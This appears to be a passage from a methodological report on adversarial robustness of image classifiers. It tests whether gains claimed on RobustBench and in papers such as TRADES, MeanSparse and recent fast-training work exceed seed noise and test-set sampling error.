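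Choosing the checkpoint on validation images instead of test images avoids inflating the reported accuracy. Holding out 1,024 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images removes only 2% of the training data. The validation scores are noisy, so researchers will often miss the true peak by a few epochs and report a slightly low accuracy.

### The top of a leaderboard

RobustBench accepts a network if it comes with a public paper and meets three technical restrictions, which exclude defences that standard attacks can't evaluate reliably. The authors share a checkpoint, and Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on it themselves. The requirements don't cover how many networks the authors trained or how they chose which one to submit, so an entry may be the best of several seeds.

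Even if each team trained only one network and submitted it, the top score would still be partly luck. All entries are tested on the same 10,000 images, so an unusually easy test set raises every score and leaves the order mostly unchanged. Luck affects the rankings through images that some networks get right and others get wrong. If ten networks were equally robust and any two disagreed on 15% of images, the highest score would be expected to exceed the group's average by 0.42 points and the runner-up by 0.15 (own calculations). Many neighbouring leaderboard entries are less than 0.15 points apart.

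Ranking also favours defences that AutoAttack fails to break properly, because their scores are too high. RobustBench partly corrects for this by ordering entries by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. Without the adaptive attack mentioned earlier, the second-ranked CIFAR-10 network would be first.

### What reusing a test set could do

Researchers have tested networks on the same CIFAR-10 images for many years, and they use earlier results to design new networks. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes the theoretical risk of this reuse. If researchers choose k models without looking at the n test images, the largest error in any measured accuracy is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If they use earlier test scores to build later models, the bias can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows much faster with k.

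Suppose 100 classifiers guess at random between two labels, and each is tested on the same 10,000 images. The best will score about 51.3%. If the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% are then reversed, a majority vote of all 100 will score about 53% on these images and 50% on new ones (own calculations). This example is artificial, but combining many small changes that each helped on the test set is somewhat similar.

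In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) measured how much reuse of the test set had inflated clean accuracy. They collected a new test set of about 2,000 images, now known as CIFAR-10.1, from Tiny Images, the collection of 80 million web images that CIFAR-10 came from. For each class, they matched the 25 most common search keywords in CIFAR-10. One author selected candidate images, another reviewed them, and the team removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

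All of the classifiers they tested did worse on the new images, most of them by 4 to 10 points. Typical networks fell from about 93% to 85%. But the ranking hardly changed, and a straight line described the relationship well:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.62 \times \text{original accuracy} - 65.5$$

Recht and colleagues found that a one-point lead on the old test set became a lead of about 1.6 points on the new one. If the best networks had been ahead because of years of selection on the old images, their leads should have shrunk. They concluded that the drop in accuracy probably came from small differences between the two sets of images, not from reuse of the old test set. The leads may have grown because the new images were harder. A bias of a few tenths of a point would be too small to detect in these results, since even the top network's score on the new images has a 95% interval from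 91.8 to 94.0%.

### Why similar networks help

Mania and colleagues suggest that reusing the test set did so little harm because the models were similar. They define the similarity of two models as the share of images that both classify correctly or both misclassify, which is one minus the share of discordant images. The average similarity among 66 ImageNet classifiers was 0.85, compared with the 0.62 expected if classifiers with the same accuracies made unrelated errors. An unusually easy test set raises the scores of similar models together, so testing many of them gives fewer separate chances for a misleading result.

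Suppose researchers test models that were chosen in advance and have 75.6% accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. By the standard calculation, which adds up each model's chance of a large error, they could test 257,397 models and still be 95% confident that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the true value. Taking the models' similarity into account allows about four times as many.

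One percentage point is 5.2 standard errors in the ImageNet calculation but only two for a robust accuracy of 50% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With a one-point margin, the standard calculation therefore allows only one network. A margin of about ±1.7 points would be needed for the measured accuracies of all 99 entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard to be that close to their true values at once (own calculations). Similarity between robust networks would narrow this margin by an amount that depends on how often they agree under attack.

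Similarity between models also does not make the ranking of the top ones reliable. Mania and colleagues point out that two models with a similarity of 0.85 can differ in accuracy by up to 15 points. Even equally accurate models will score slightly differently by chance.

### Robust accuracy on new images

Croce and colleagues used only 39 networks to find the correlation between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on newer test images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured robust accuracy for 706 networks in *OODRobustBench*, including 396 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their new images include CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, a second recollection of the dataset from the same source, with 2,000 test images in each. They also tested images corrupted by, for example, noise or fog.

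AutoAttack would have taken too long for so many evaluations, so the study used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. On the original test sets, accuracy under MM5 differed from accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 0.16 points, but the gap had a standard deviation of 0.32 points across networks. Changing the attack therefore added about as much noise to a comparison as changing the seed.

For most kinds of new images, a straight-line fit to robust accuracy on the original test set explained over 90% of the variance between networks in robust accuracy on the new images (R² above 0.9). The exceptions Li and colleagues name include artistic renditions and some corruptions, but not CIFAR-10.1 or CIFAR-10.2. This is good evidence that the broad ranking of robust networks does not depend on the particular 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

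A high R² over a wide range of networks is much weaker evidence about small gaps between them. If robust accuracies on the new images had a standard deviation of 5 points across networks, an R² of 0.9 would still leave individual networks about 1.6 points from the line (own calculation). Among the best networks, five have 66.0 to 67.7% robust accuracy on the original test set and average 42.3 to 42.7% over the changed images. The two of the five that score highest on the original test set have the lowest averages over the changed images.

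This reversal does not prove that the two leaders were lucky, because corrupted copies of the original test images carry half the weight in the average, and some training methods may cope better with corruption. Only the re-collected test sets come close to a fresh sample from the original population, and they are too small to check a one-point gain. If two networks disagree on 10% of images under attack, the 95% interval for their difference is ±1.4 points on 2,000 images and about ±1.0 on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 together (own calculations).

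ImageNet is better suited to this because RobustBench uses only 5,000 of its 50,000 validation images. Running AutoAttack on the other 45,000 would narrow the same interval to about ±0.3 points and take about 14 hours for a ResNet-18 on one GPU (own calculations). Those images would fairly test the leaderboard's order only for networks whose developers had not used them to choose a checkpoint.

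## Which published gains survive error bars

If the spread across runs is 0.23 points, a gain between two single runs must exceed 0.64 points to stand out, as calculated earlier. If the spread is 0.6 points, the gain must exceed 1.66 points (own calculation). Published gains above 1.66 points survive both assumptions, and those below 0.64 points survive neither. Whether a gain in between survives depends on how much the training recipe's results vary between runs.

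### Ablations with one run per setting

Pang and colleagues changed one training setting at a time on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, trained most settings once, and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. Their tables still allow an estimate of the noise. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 with TRADES on five seeds at each of two budgets, and the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy was 0.10 points at 8/255 and 0.24 at 0.031 (about 7.9/255). They also tried six versions of warm-up, which raises the learning rate or the perturbation budget gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs. The standard deviation across the six versions was 0.15 points for ResNet-18 and 0.17 for WideResNet-34-10, which estimates the noise between repeated runs if the versions are equally good.

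Pooling all four figures gives a spread of 0.17 points, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.25 (own calculations). For this paper, the 0.23-point spread from the ten-run baseline of Gowal and colleagues is therefore a slightly cautious assumption, and 0.6 points is a very cautious one. The table applies both values to accuracy under AutoAttack, except in the last row (gaps and verdicts are own calculations).

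| Change | Network | Gap in points | Runs per setting | Spread assumed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 | WideResNet-34-10 | +3.47 | 1 | 0.6 | Survives |
| Stopping PGD early during training | Both | −1.9 to −2.8 | 1 | 0.6 | Survives, as a loss |
| Label smoothing, best of four levels | ResNet-18 | +0.73 | 1 | 0.23 | Borderline |
| Warm-up, six versions | Both | −0.03 to −0.49 | 1 | 0.23 | Within noise |
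| Batch normalisation in eval mode | Six networks | −0.34 to +0.24 | 1 | 0.23 | Within noise |
| The same, clean accuracy | Six networks | +0.89 to +1.91 | 1 | Scatter of the six gaps | Survives |

**Weight decay.** The larger weight decay raised robust accuracy from 48.72% to 52.19%. Even with a spread of 0.6 points, the interval for this gain runs from 1.8 to 5.1 points. Treating the two networks' test images as separate samples widens it to between 1.3 and 5.6. The tables contain nine more pairs of WideResNets that differ only in this setting, trained with PGD, TRADES, or two faster methods. The larger weight decay gave higher robust accuracy in all ten comparisons, by 1.1 to 4.2 points (own calculations). A smaller weight decay makes overfitting start earlier, so Pang and colleagues also cut the learning rate sooner for the smaller values, and 0.0005 still gave the most robust network.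 They report a loss of more than seven points for a poor weight decay under PGD-10. Under AutoAttack, the largest loss on the same network is 5.8 points (own calculation), which is still far larger than the noise.

**Label smoothing.** All four smoothing levels raised the ResNet-18's robust accuracy, from 48.51% to between 48.76% and 49.24%. Picking the best of four runs exaggerates the gain. If smoothing had no effect, the best of four would still beat a single baseline by the observed 0.73 points or more about 4% of the time if the standard deviation between runs were 0.23 points, and 44% of the time if it were 0.6 (own calculations). All four levels also beat the baseline on the WideResNet-34-10, by 0.5 to 0.8 points. If smoothing had no effect, the baseline would come last of five on both networks only one time in 25, so a small gain on these two networks is likely.

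However, the gain is smaller in other settings. Smoothing added 0.2 to 0.3 points to a WideResNet-34-10 with a smooth activation function, and changed a larger one by −0.25 to +0.02 points. Gowal and colleagues found no clear effect in their own runs. The gain also depends on the attack. Under 1,000 steps of PGD with ten restarts, the ResNet-18 gained 0.5 to 0.7 points when the attack maximised cross-entropy, but the change was only −0.1 to +0.35 when it maximised a margin loss (own calculations). Pang and colleagues themselves warn that smoothing can hide gradients from an attack. The evidence therefore supports a gain only about half as large as the claimed "0.5 to 1 point".

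**Warm-up.** None of the twelve warm-up runs beat its baseline, but there were only two baseline runs, one per network. If warm-up has no effect, each baseline has a one in seven chance of coming first among its seven runs, so both do so one time in 49. Three variants of the usual optimiser, unrelated to warm-up, also failed to beat the same baselines on either network. The most likely explanation is that both baseline runs were a little lucky. Whatever the cause, the data don't support a gain from warm-up, and Pang and colleagues call its effect marginal.

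**Batch normalisation.** A batch normalisation layer rescales a network's internal signals using the mean and variance of the current batch in train mode and stored averages in eval mode. Pang and colleagues compared the two modes for the step in which PGD perturbs the training images. Under AutoAttack, eval mode was better on three network architectures and worse on three. The average effect was −0.04 points (95% interval −0.31 to +0.23). The scatter of the six gaps implies a spread of 0.18 points across runs, close to the pooled 0.17. Four more pairs trained with TRADES gave gaps of +0.60, −0.03, −0.59 and +0.17, which are more scattered but also centred near zero (own calculations).

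Eval mode raised clean accuracy on all six architectures, by 1.2 points on average, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.6 (own calculations). Clean accuracy can vary by more than a point between seeds, so a gain in one pair would be weak evidence, but the same sign in all six is stronger. Six pairs with separately trained baselines are also much better evidence than the twelve warm-up runs, despite being fewer.

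One published trick saves computation by stopping the PGD attack on a training image early. Under PGD-10, this lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points, most of which a reader could dismiss as seed noise. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 2.8 points on both networks at every setting (own calculations), so the loss is real and most of it did not show up under PGD-10.

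Replacing ReLU, the usual activation function, with the smooth function Softplus added 1.4 points in each of two pairs of TRADES-trained ResNet-18s. On six pairs of WideResNets, the effect ranged from −0.44 to +0.51 points (own calculations). This fits Pang and colleagues' conclusion that smooth functions help small networks more.

Pang and colleagues also claimed a new best result among methods without extra data on the AutoAttack leaderboard of the time. Their five TRADES runs averaged 53.94%, compared with 53.74% for the previous leader, a larger network. This lead of 0.20 points, or 20 images, is within noise, since another run of their recipe could easily land 0.3 points from the mean (own calculation). The five runs are much better evidence for the more important claim in the same table, that the original TRADES network had been trained with a poor weight decay.

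### TRADES against ten runs of PGD training

Rice and colleagues had suggested that PGD training with early stopping performs as well as TRADES. Gowal and colleagues disagreed, on the strength of this comparison:

| Training | CIFAR-10 only, robust | With extra images, robust | With extra images, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten runs | 50.80 ± 0.23% | 58.41 ± 0.25% | 90.93 ± 0.25% |
| TRADES, one figure | 51.91% | 59.45% | 88.36% |
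| MART, one figure | 51.93% | 58.25% | 90.45% |
| PGD with a training budget of 9.6/255, one figure | 51.81% | 58.77% | 89.39% |

With extra images, TRADES is 1.04 points ahead of PGD training in robust accuracy. A new PGD run would fall within 0.59 points of the ten-run mean (57.8% to 59.0%) 95% of the time, and the TRADES network is above that range. Without extra images, the lead is 1.11 points and the margin is 0.55 (own calculations). Based on the ten runs, these two TRADES networks are more robust than PGD training normally produces with these settings.

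Each setting has only one TRADES figure, so these results do not show how much TRADES itself varies. If TRADES has the same spread as PGD training, its average lead with extra images is between 0.45 and 1.63 points. The lead stops being significant once the spread of TRADES exceeds about 0.5 points (own calculations). Pang and colleagues measured spreads of 0.10 and 0.24 on a larger network, and ten TRADES runs in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* had a spread of 0.39. Madaan and colleagues found 0.7, and at that spread neither comparison would be significant on its own. If the true lead is the same in both data settings, the average of the two measured leads is 2.2 standard errors above zero even at a spread of 0.7 (own calculation).

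The TRADES figures also come from the better of two networks on validation images, which can add up to about 0.1 points.

Another group, Pang and colleagues, also found TRADES ahead of PGD training. With weight decay 0.0005 and eval mode, the gain was 0.3 points on ResNet-18, 2.0 on WideResNet-34-10 and 1.3 on WideResNet-34-20 (own calculations). So it is reasonable to believe that TRADES is more robust than PGD training at the usual settings. The size of the gain is much less certain and probably depends on the network.

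The lead of TRADES over PGD training also depends on how well the PGD baseline is tuned. When Gowal and colleagues trained with PGD at a budget of 9.6/255 and tested at the usual 8/255, the lead shrank to 0.10 points without extra training images and 0.68 points with them. The smaller lead amounts to ten test images, and the larger one is right at the limit of what a comparison of two single runs can distinguish from noise (own calculations). Gowal and colleagues report that TRADES did not benefit in the same way from a larger training budget. The ten runs all used the default budget, so they cannot settle whether TRADES beats a tuned PGD baseline.

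TRADES also had lower clean accuracy than PGD. With extra images, the gap was 2.6 points, ten times the spread of the PGD runs. Without them, the gap was 2.1 points, which could be noise because clean accuracy varied so much across the PGD runs (±1.20).

MART's gain over PGD training did not carry over to the setting with extra images. Without them, on CIFAR-10, MART improved on PGD training by more than a point, with the same statistical support as TRADES, which it matched to within two test images. With extra images, it was 0.16 points below the PGD mean.

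In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, a gain that survives even at a spread of 0.6. They call a further increase to a million "detrimental" because of a 0.23-point drop between two single results, but that drop would have to be three times as large to be distinguishable from noise (own calculations). Averaging the network's weights over the course of training added 1.41 points without extra images and 0.73 with them, at the best of several averaging rates. The first gain is clear, but the second is only just outside the range for a new PGD run.

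### Gaps on the RobustBench leaderboard

These are the top ten CIFAR-10 entries in a copy of the RobustBench table from April 2026 (gaps are own calculations):

| Rank | Network | Synthetic training images | Robust accuracy | Lead over next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 73.71% | 0.61 |
| 2 | Network 1 with MeanSparse | 300 million | 73.10% | 1.51 |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 71.59% | 0.52 |
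| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 71.07% | 0.38 |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 0.98 |
| 6 | Two networks combined | 50 million | 69.71% | 0.77 |
| 7 | Network 4 with MeanSparse | 50 million | 68.94% | 0.88 |
| 8 | Two networks combined | 50 million | 68.06% | 0.33 |
| 9 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.73% | 0.42 |
| 10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | – |

The median gap is 0.61 points. If neighbouring networks disagree on 10% of the test images, a lead must be at least 0.62 points to be significant under McNemar's test, and four of the nine gaps exceed this. If they disagree on 20%, the threshold is 0.88 points and only two gaps are clearly above it (own calculations). These tests compare only the submitted networks, so they don't show whether one method is better than another.

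Ranks 9 and 10 come close to a fair comparison of methods, because both are WideResNet-28-10 networks trained with 20 million synthetic images. They come from different papers, and the newer paper proposes a different loss. Its network leads by 0.42 points, which is below the limit of 0.64 for two single runs. The leaderboard therefore does not show that the new loss is better, though the paper may have other evidence.

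Seven WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without extra data, from papers published between 2020 and 2024, score 56.17, 56.26, 56.94, 57.09, 57.30, 57.81 and 58.04%. Only one of the six gaps between neighbours exceeds 0.64 points. The full range is 1.87 points, whereas seven runs of a single method would typically span about 0.6 points if the standard deviation across seeds is 0.23, and about 1.6 if it is 0.6 (own calculations). At the lower standard deviation, there has been real progress from the bottom of this group to the top, though the order of neighbours is unreliable, while at the higher one, seeds alone could produce almost the whole range.

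Larger networks and more data have produced much bigger steps on the same leaderboard (gains are own calculations):

| Change | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 extra photographs, WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% → 65.87% | 8.73 |
| 1 million → 20 million synthetic images from a better generator, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% → 67.31% | 6.58 |
| PreActResNet-18 → WideResNet-28-10, 100 million synthetic images | 58.50% → 63.38% | 4.88 |
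| WideResNet-28-10 → WideResNet-70-16, 100 million synthetic images | 63.38% → 66.10% | 2.72 |
| WideResNet-82-8 → WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 71.59% → 73.71% | 2.12 |
| WideResNet-70-16 → WideResNet-106-16, 1 million synthetic images | 64.20% → 64.58% | 0.38 |
| WideResNet-34-20 → WideResNet-70-16, no extra data | 56.82% → 57.14% | 0.32 |

The first five gains exceed 1.66 points and survive the error bars at either spread, although each comes from one network per setting. The gain from using 20 million images instead of 1 million compares results from two papers, so other changes in the recipe contribute to it. The gains in the last two rows are within noise. They suggest that enlarging an already large network helps little unless the training data also grow, but either row could still reflect a real gain of half a point.

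Some entries also face a slightly easier test. RobustBench marks seven networks as evaluated at 0.031 instead of 8/255, a budget smaller by about a tenth of 1/255. In the repeated TRADES runs of Pang and colleagues, the five runs at 0.031 averaged 0.34 points more than the five at 8/255, with a Welch interval from 0.05 to 0.63. The PGD-trained WideResNets of de Jorge and colleagues lost about 3.7 points for each additional 1/255 of budget, which predicts a difference of 0.35 points (own calculations). The entry at rank 66 was evaluated at 0.031 and still trails rank 65, evaluated at 8/255, by 0.08 points. At equal budgets, the gap would probably be about 0.4 points.

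### An entry built from another entry's weights

The network at rank 2 has the same trained weights as the network at rank 1. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) froze the weights of networks that others had trained and inserted an operation before each activation function. They computed the mean and standard deviation of each channel (one of the streams of numbers that a layer produces) over the training images. If a value is within a fixed multiple of the standard deviation from its channel's mean, the operation replaces it with the mean. The researchers searched for the multiple that gave the best robustness without losing much clean accuracy. Their reasoning is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them.

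Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. The 1.66-point threshold for comparing two single runs doesn't apply to this 1.57-point gain, because no one retrained anything and so there is no seed variance between the two networks. Amini and colleagues make this point and add that AutoAttack's own randomness is negligible. Only test-set sampling error remains, and it should be measured with a paired comparison.

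A paired comparison is possible even without results for each image. The original network fails on 2,629 test images and the modified one on 2,472, so they disagree on at most 5,101. Even at that maximum, McNemar's z would be 157/√5,101, or 2.2, which is significant at the 5% level. If they disagree on 500 images, which is more plausible for two networks with the same weights, z is 7.0 (own calculations). In either case, sampling error is unlikely to explain the gain.

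The gain was nevertheless an artefact of the attack. The inserted operation has a gradient of zero wherever it replaces a value with the mean, so a gradient-based attack receives no signal through those values. The evaluators behind the RobustBench figure used a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker computes gradients as if a smooth function stood in place of the troublesome operation. With it, AutoAttack's versions of PGD lowered robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. MeanSparse entries built on two other networks fell in the same way, including one on the CIFAR-100 table of RobustBench:

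| Original network | Original accuracy | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The stronger attack lowered the robust accuracy of the three modified networks by 2.2, 3.1 and 2.5 points, more than the gain claimed for each, so all three ended up below the originals. The leading network's drop of 2.18 points is five times the binomial standard error and more than 100 times the spread that Croce and colleagues found when they repeated AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network (own calculations).

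Amini and colleagues tested an attack with full knowledge of MeanSparse and reported that it lowered robust accuracy only slightly, leaving the modified networks well ahead. They acknowledged that MeanSparse masks gradients, but also reported gains against attacks that use no gradients. These checks were sensible, but the later evaluation still found a stronger attack. It is less clear whether MeanSparse lowers robust accuracy. The leading network's 0.61-point deficit is significant only if the versions with and without MeanSparse disagree on fewer than about 970 images (own calculation), but the deficit on all three networks makes harm more likely than a benefit.

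### Examples from 2025 and 2026

New papers still often claim gains of half a point to two points in robust accuracy. The cases below are examples, not a survey of the field, so the share that survives error bars can't be generalized to all published gains. All gaps and intervals were calculated for this report, and the intervals account for variation between seeds but not for the choice of test images.

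| Paper | Comparison | Runs | Gap and 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan, 2026 | New single-step method against the best earlier one, CIFAR-10 | 4 against a copied figure | 0.46 (−0.25 to 1.17) | Not established |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | Two versions of a single-step method, sparse attacks, CIFAR-10 | 3 each | 0.9 (−0.6 to 2.4) | Not established |
| *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement*, 2025 | Multi-step PGD training against a single-step method, CIFAR-100 | 3 each | 0.85 (0.6 to 1.1) | Survives |
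| *Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, 2026 | Plain PGD training from another paper against a plug-in, CIFAR-10 | One figure each | 2.6 (0.9 to 4.3) | Survives |

Whether Pan's gain survives depends on the baseline, which was copied from an earlier paper. The interval assumes that the baseline figure is a single run with the same spread as Pan's own four runs, 0.20 points. If it were the mean of three such runs, the interval would shrink to about ±0.4 and the gain would just survive. Neither calculation allows for differences in training settings between the two papers. Rerunning the earlier method three or four times in Pan's code would show whether the gain holds.

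*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that a gap below one point can survive error bars. It proposes AAER, a method that prevents catastrophic overfitting in single-step training, and reports means and standard deviations under AutoAttack over three seeds at four perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-100 at the smallest budget, the N-AAER variant reached 22.93 ± 0.10%, while slower multi-step PGD training reached 23.78 ± 0.08%. PGD training also led at the other three budgets, by 0.88, 0.58 and 0.67 points. The pooled standard deviation is only 0.13 points, so three runs per method give an interval of about ±0.2 points on the gap at each budget (own calculations). The data therefore establish both the sign and the size of the gap, with the single-step method slightly less robust than the method it aims to replace.

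The same number of seeds would not have been enough for every method in the paper. Two-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 scored 42.97 ± 0.65% at the smallest budget. With that spread, a competing method, also run three times, would have to lead by about 1.5 points for the difference to exceed seed noise (own calculation).

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports each method's accuracy at the epoch with the best PGD-10 accuracy and at the last epoch. The last-epoch figure involves no selection, so a gain in both figures is more convincing than a gain in the best-epoch figure alone. The paper trains a ResNet-18 for 110 epochs with the same batch size, weight decay and learning-rate cuts as Pang and colleagues, so their seed-to-seed spread of 0.17 points is a fair first guess for its multi-step baselines. With that spread, a gap between two single runs would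 need to reach about 0.5 points to be distinguishable from seed noise (own calculation). The paper's single-step methods may vary more.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* compares its module with other plug-ins, which are added to an existing training method. One of them, FSR, from 2023, has a robust accuracy of 45.92% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In 2020, Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% with the same architecture and plain PGD training, without a plug-in. Both groups trained with ten PGD steps of size 2/255, but their learning-rate schedules differ, and other settings may too. The 2.6-point gap is larger than the noise at a spread of 0.6. A new module could therefore beat FSR by one or two points over any number of seeds and still be less robust than a well-tuned network from six years earlier.
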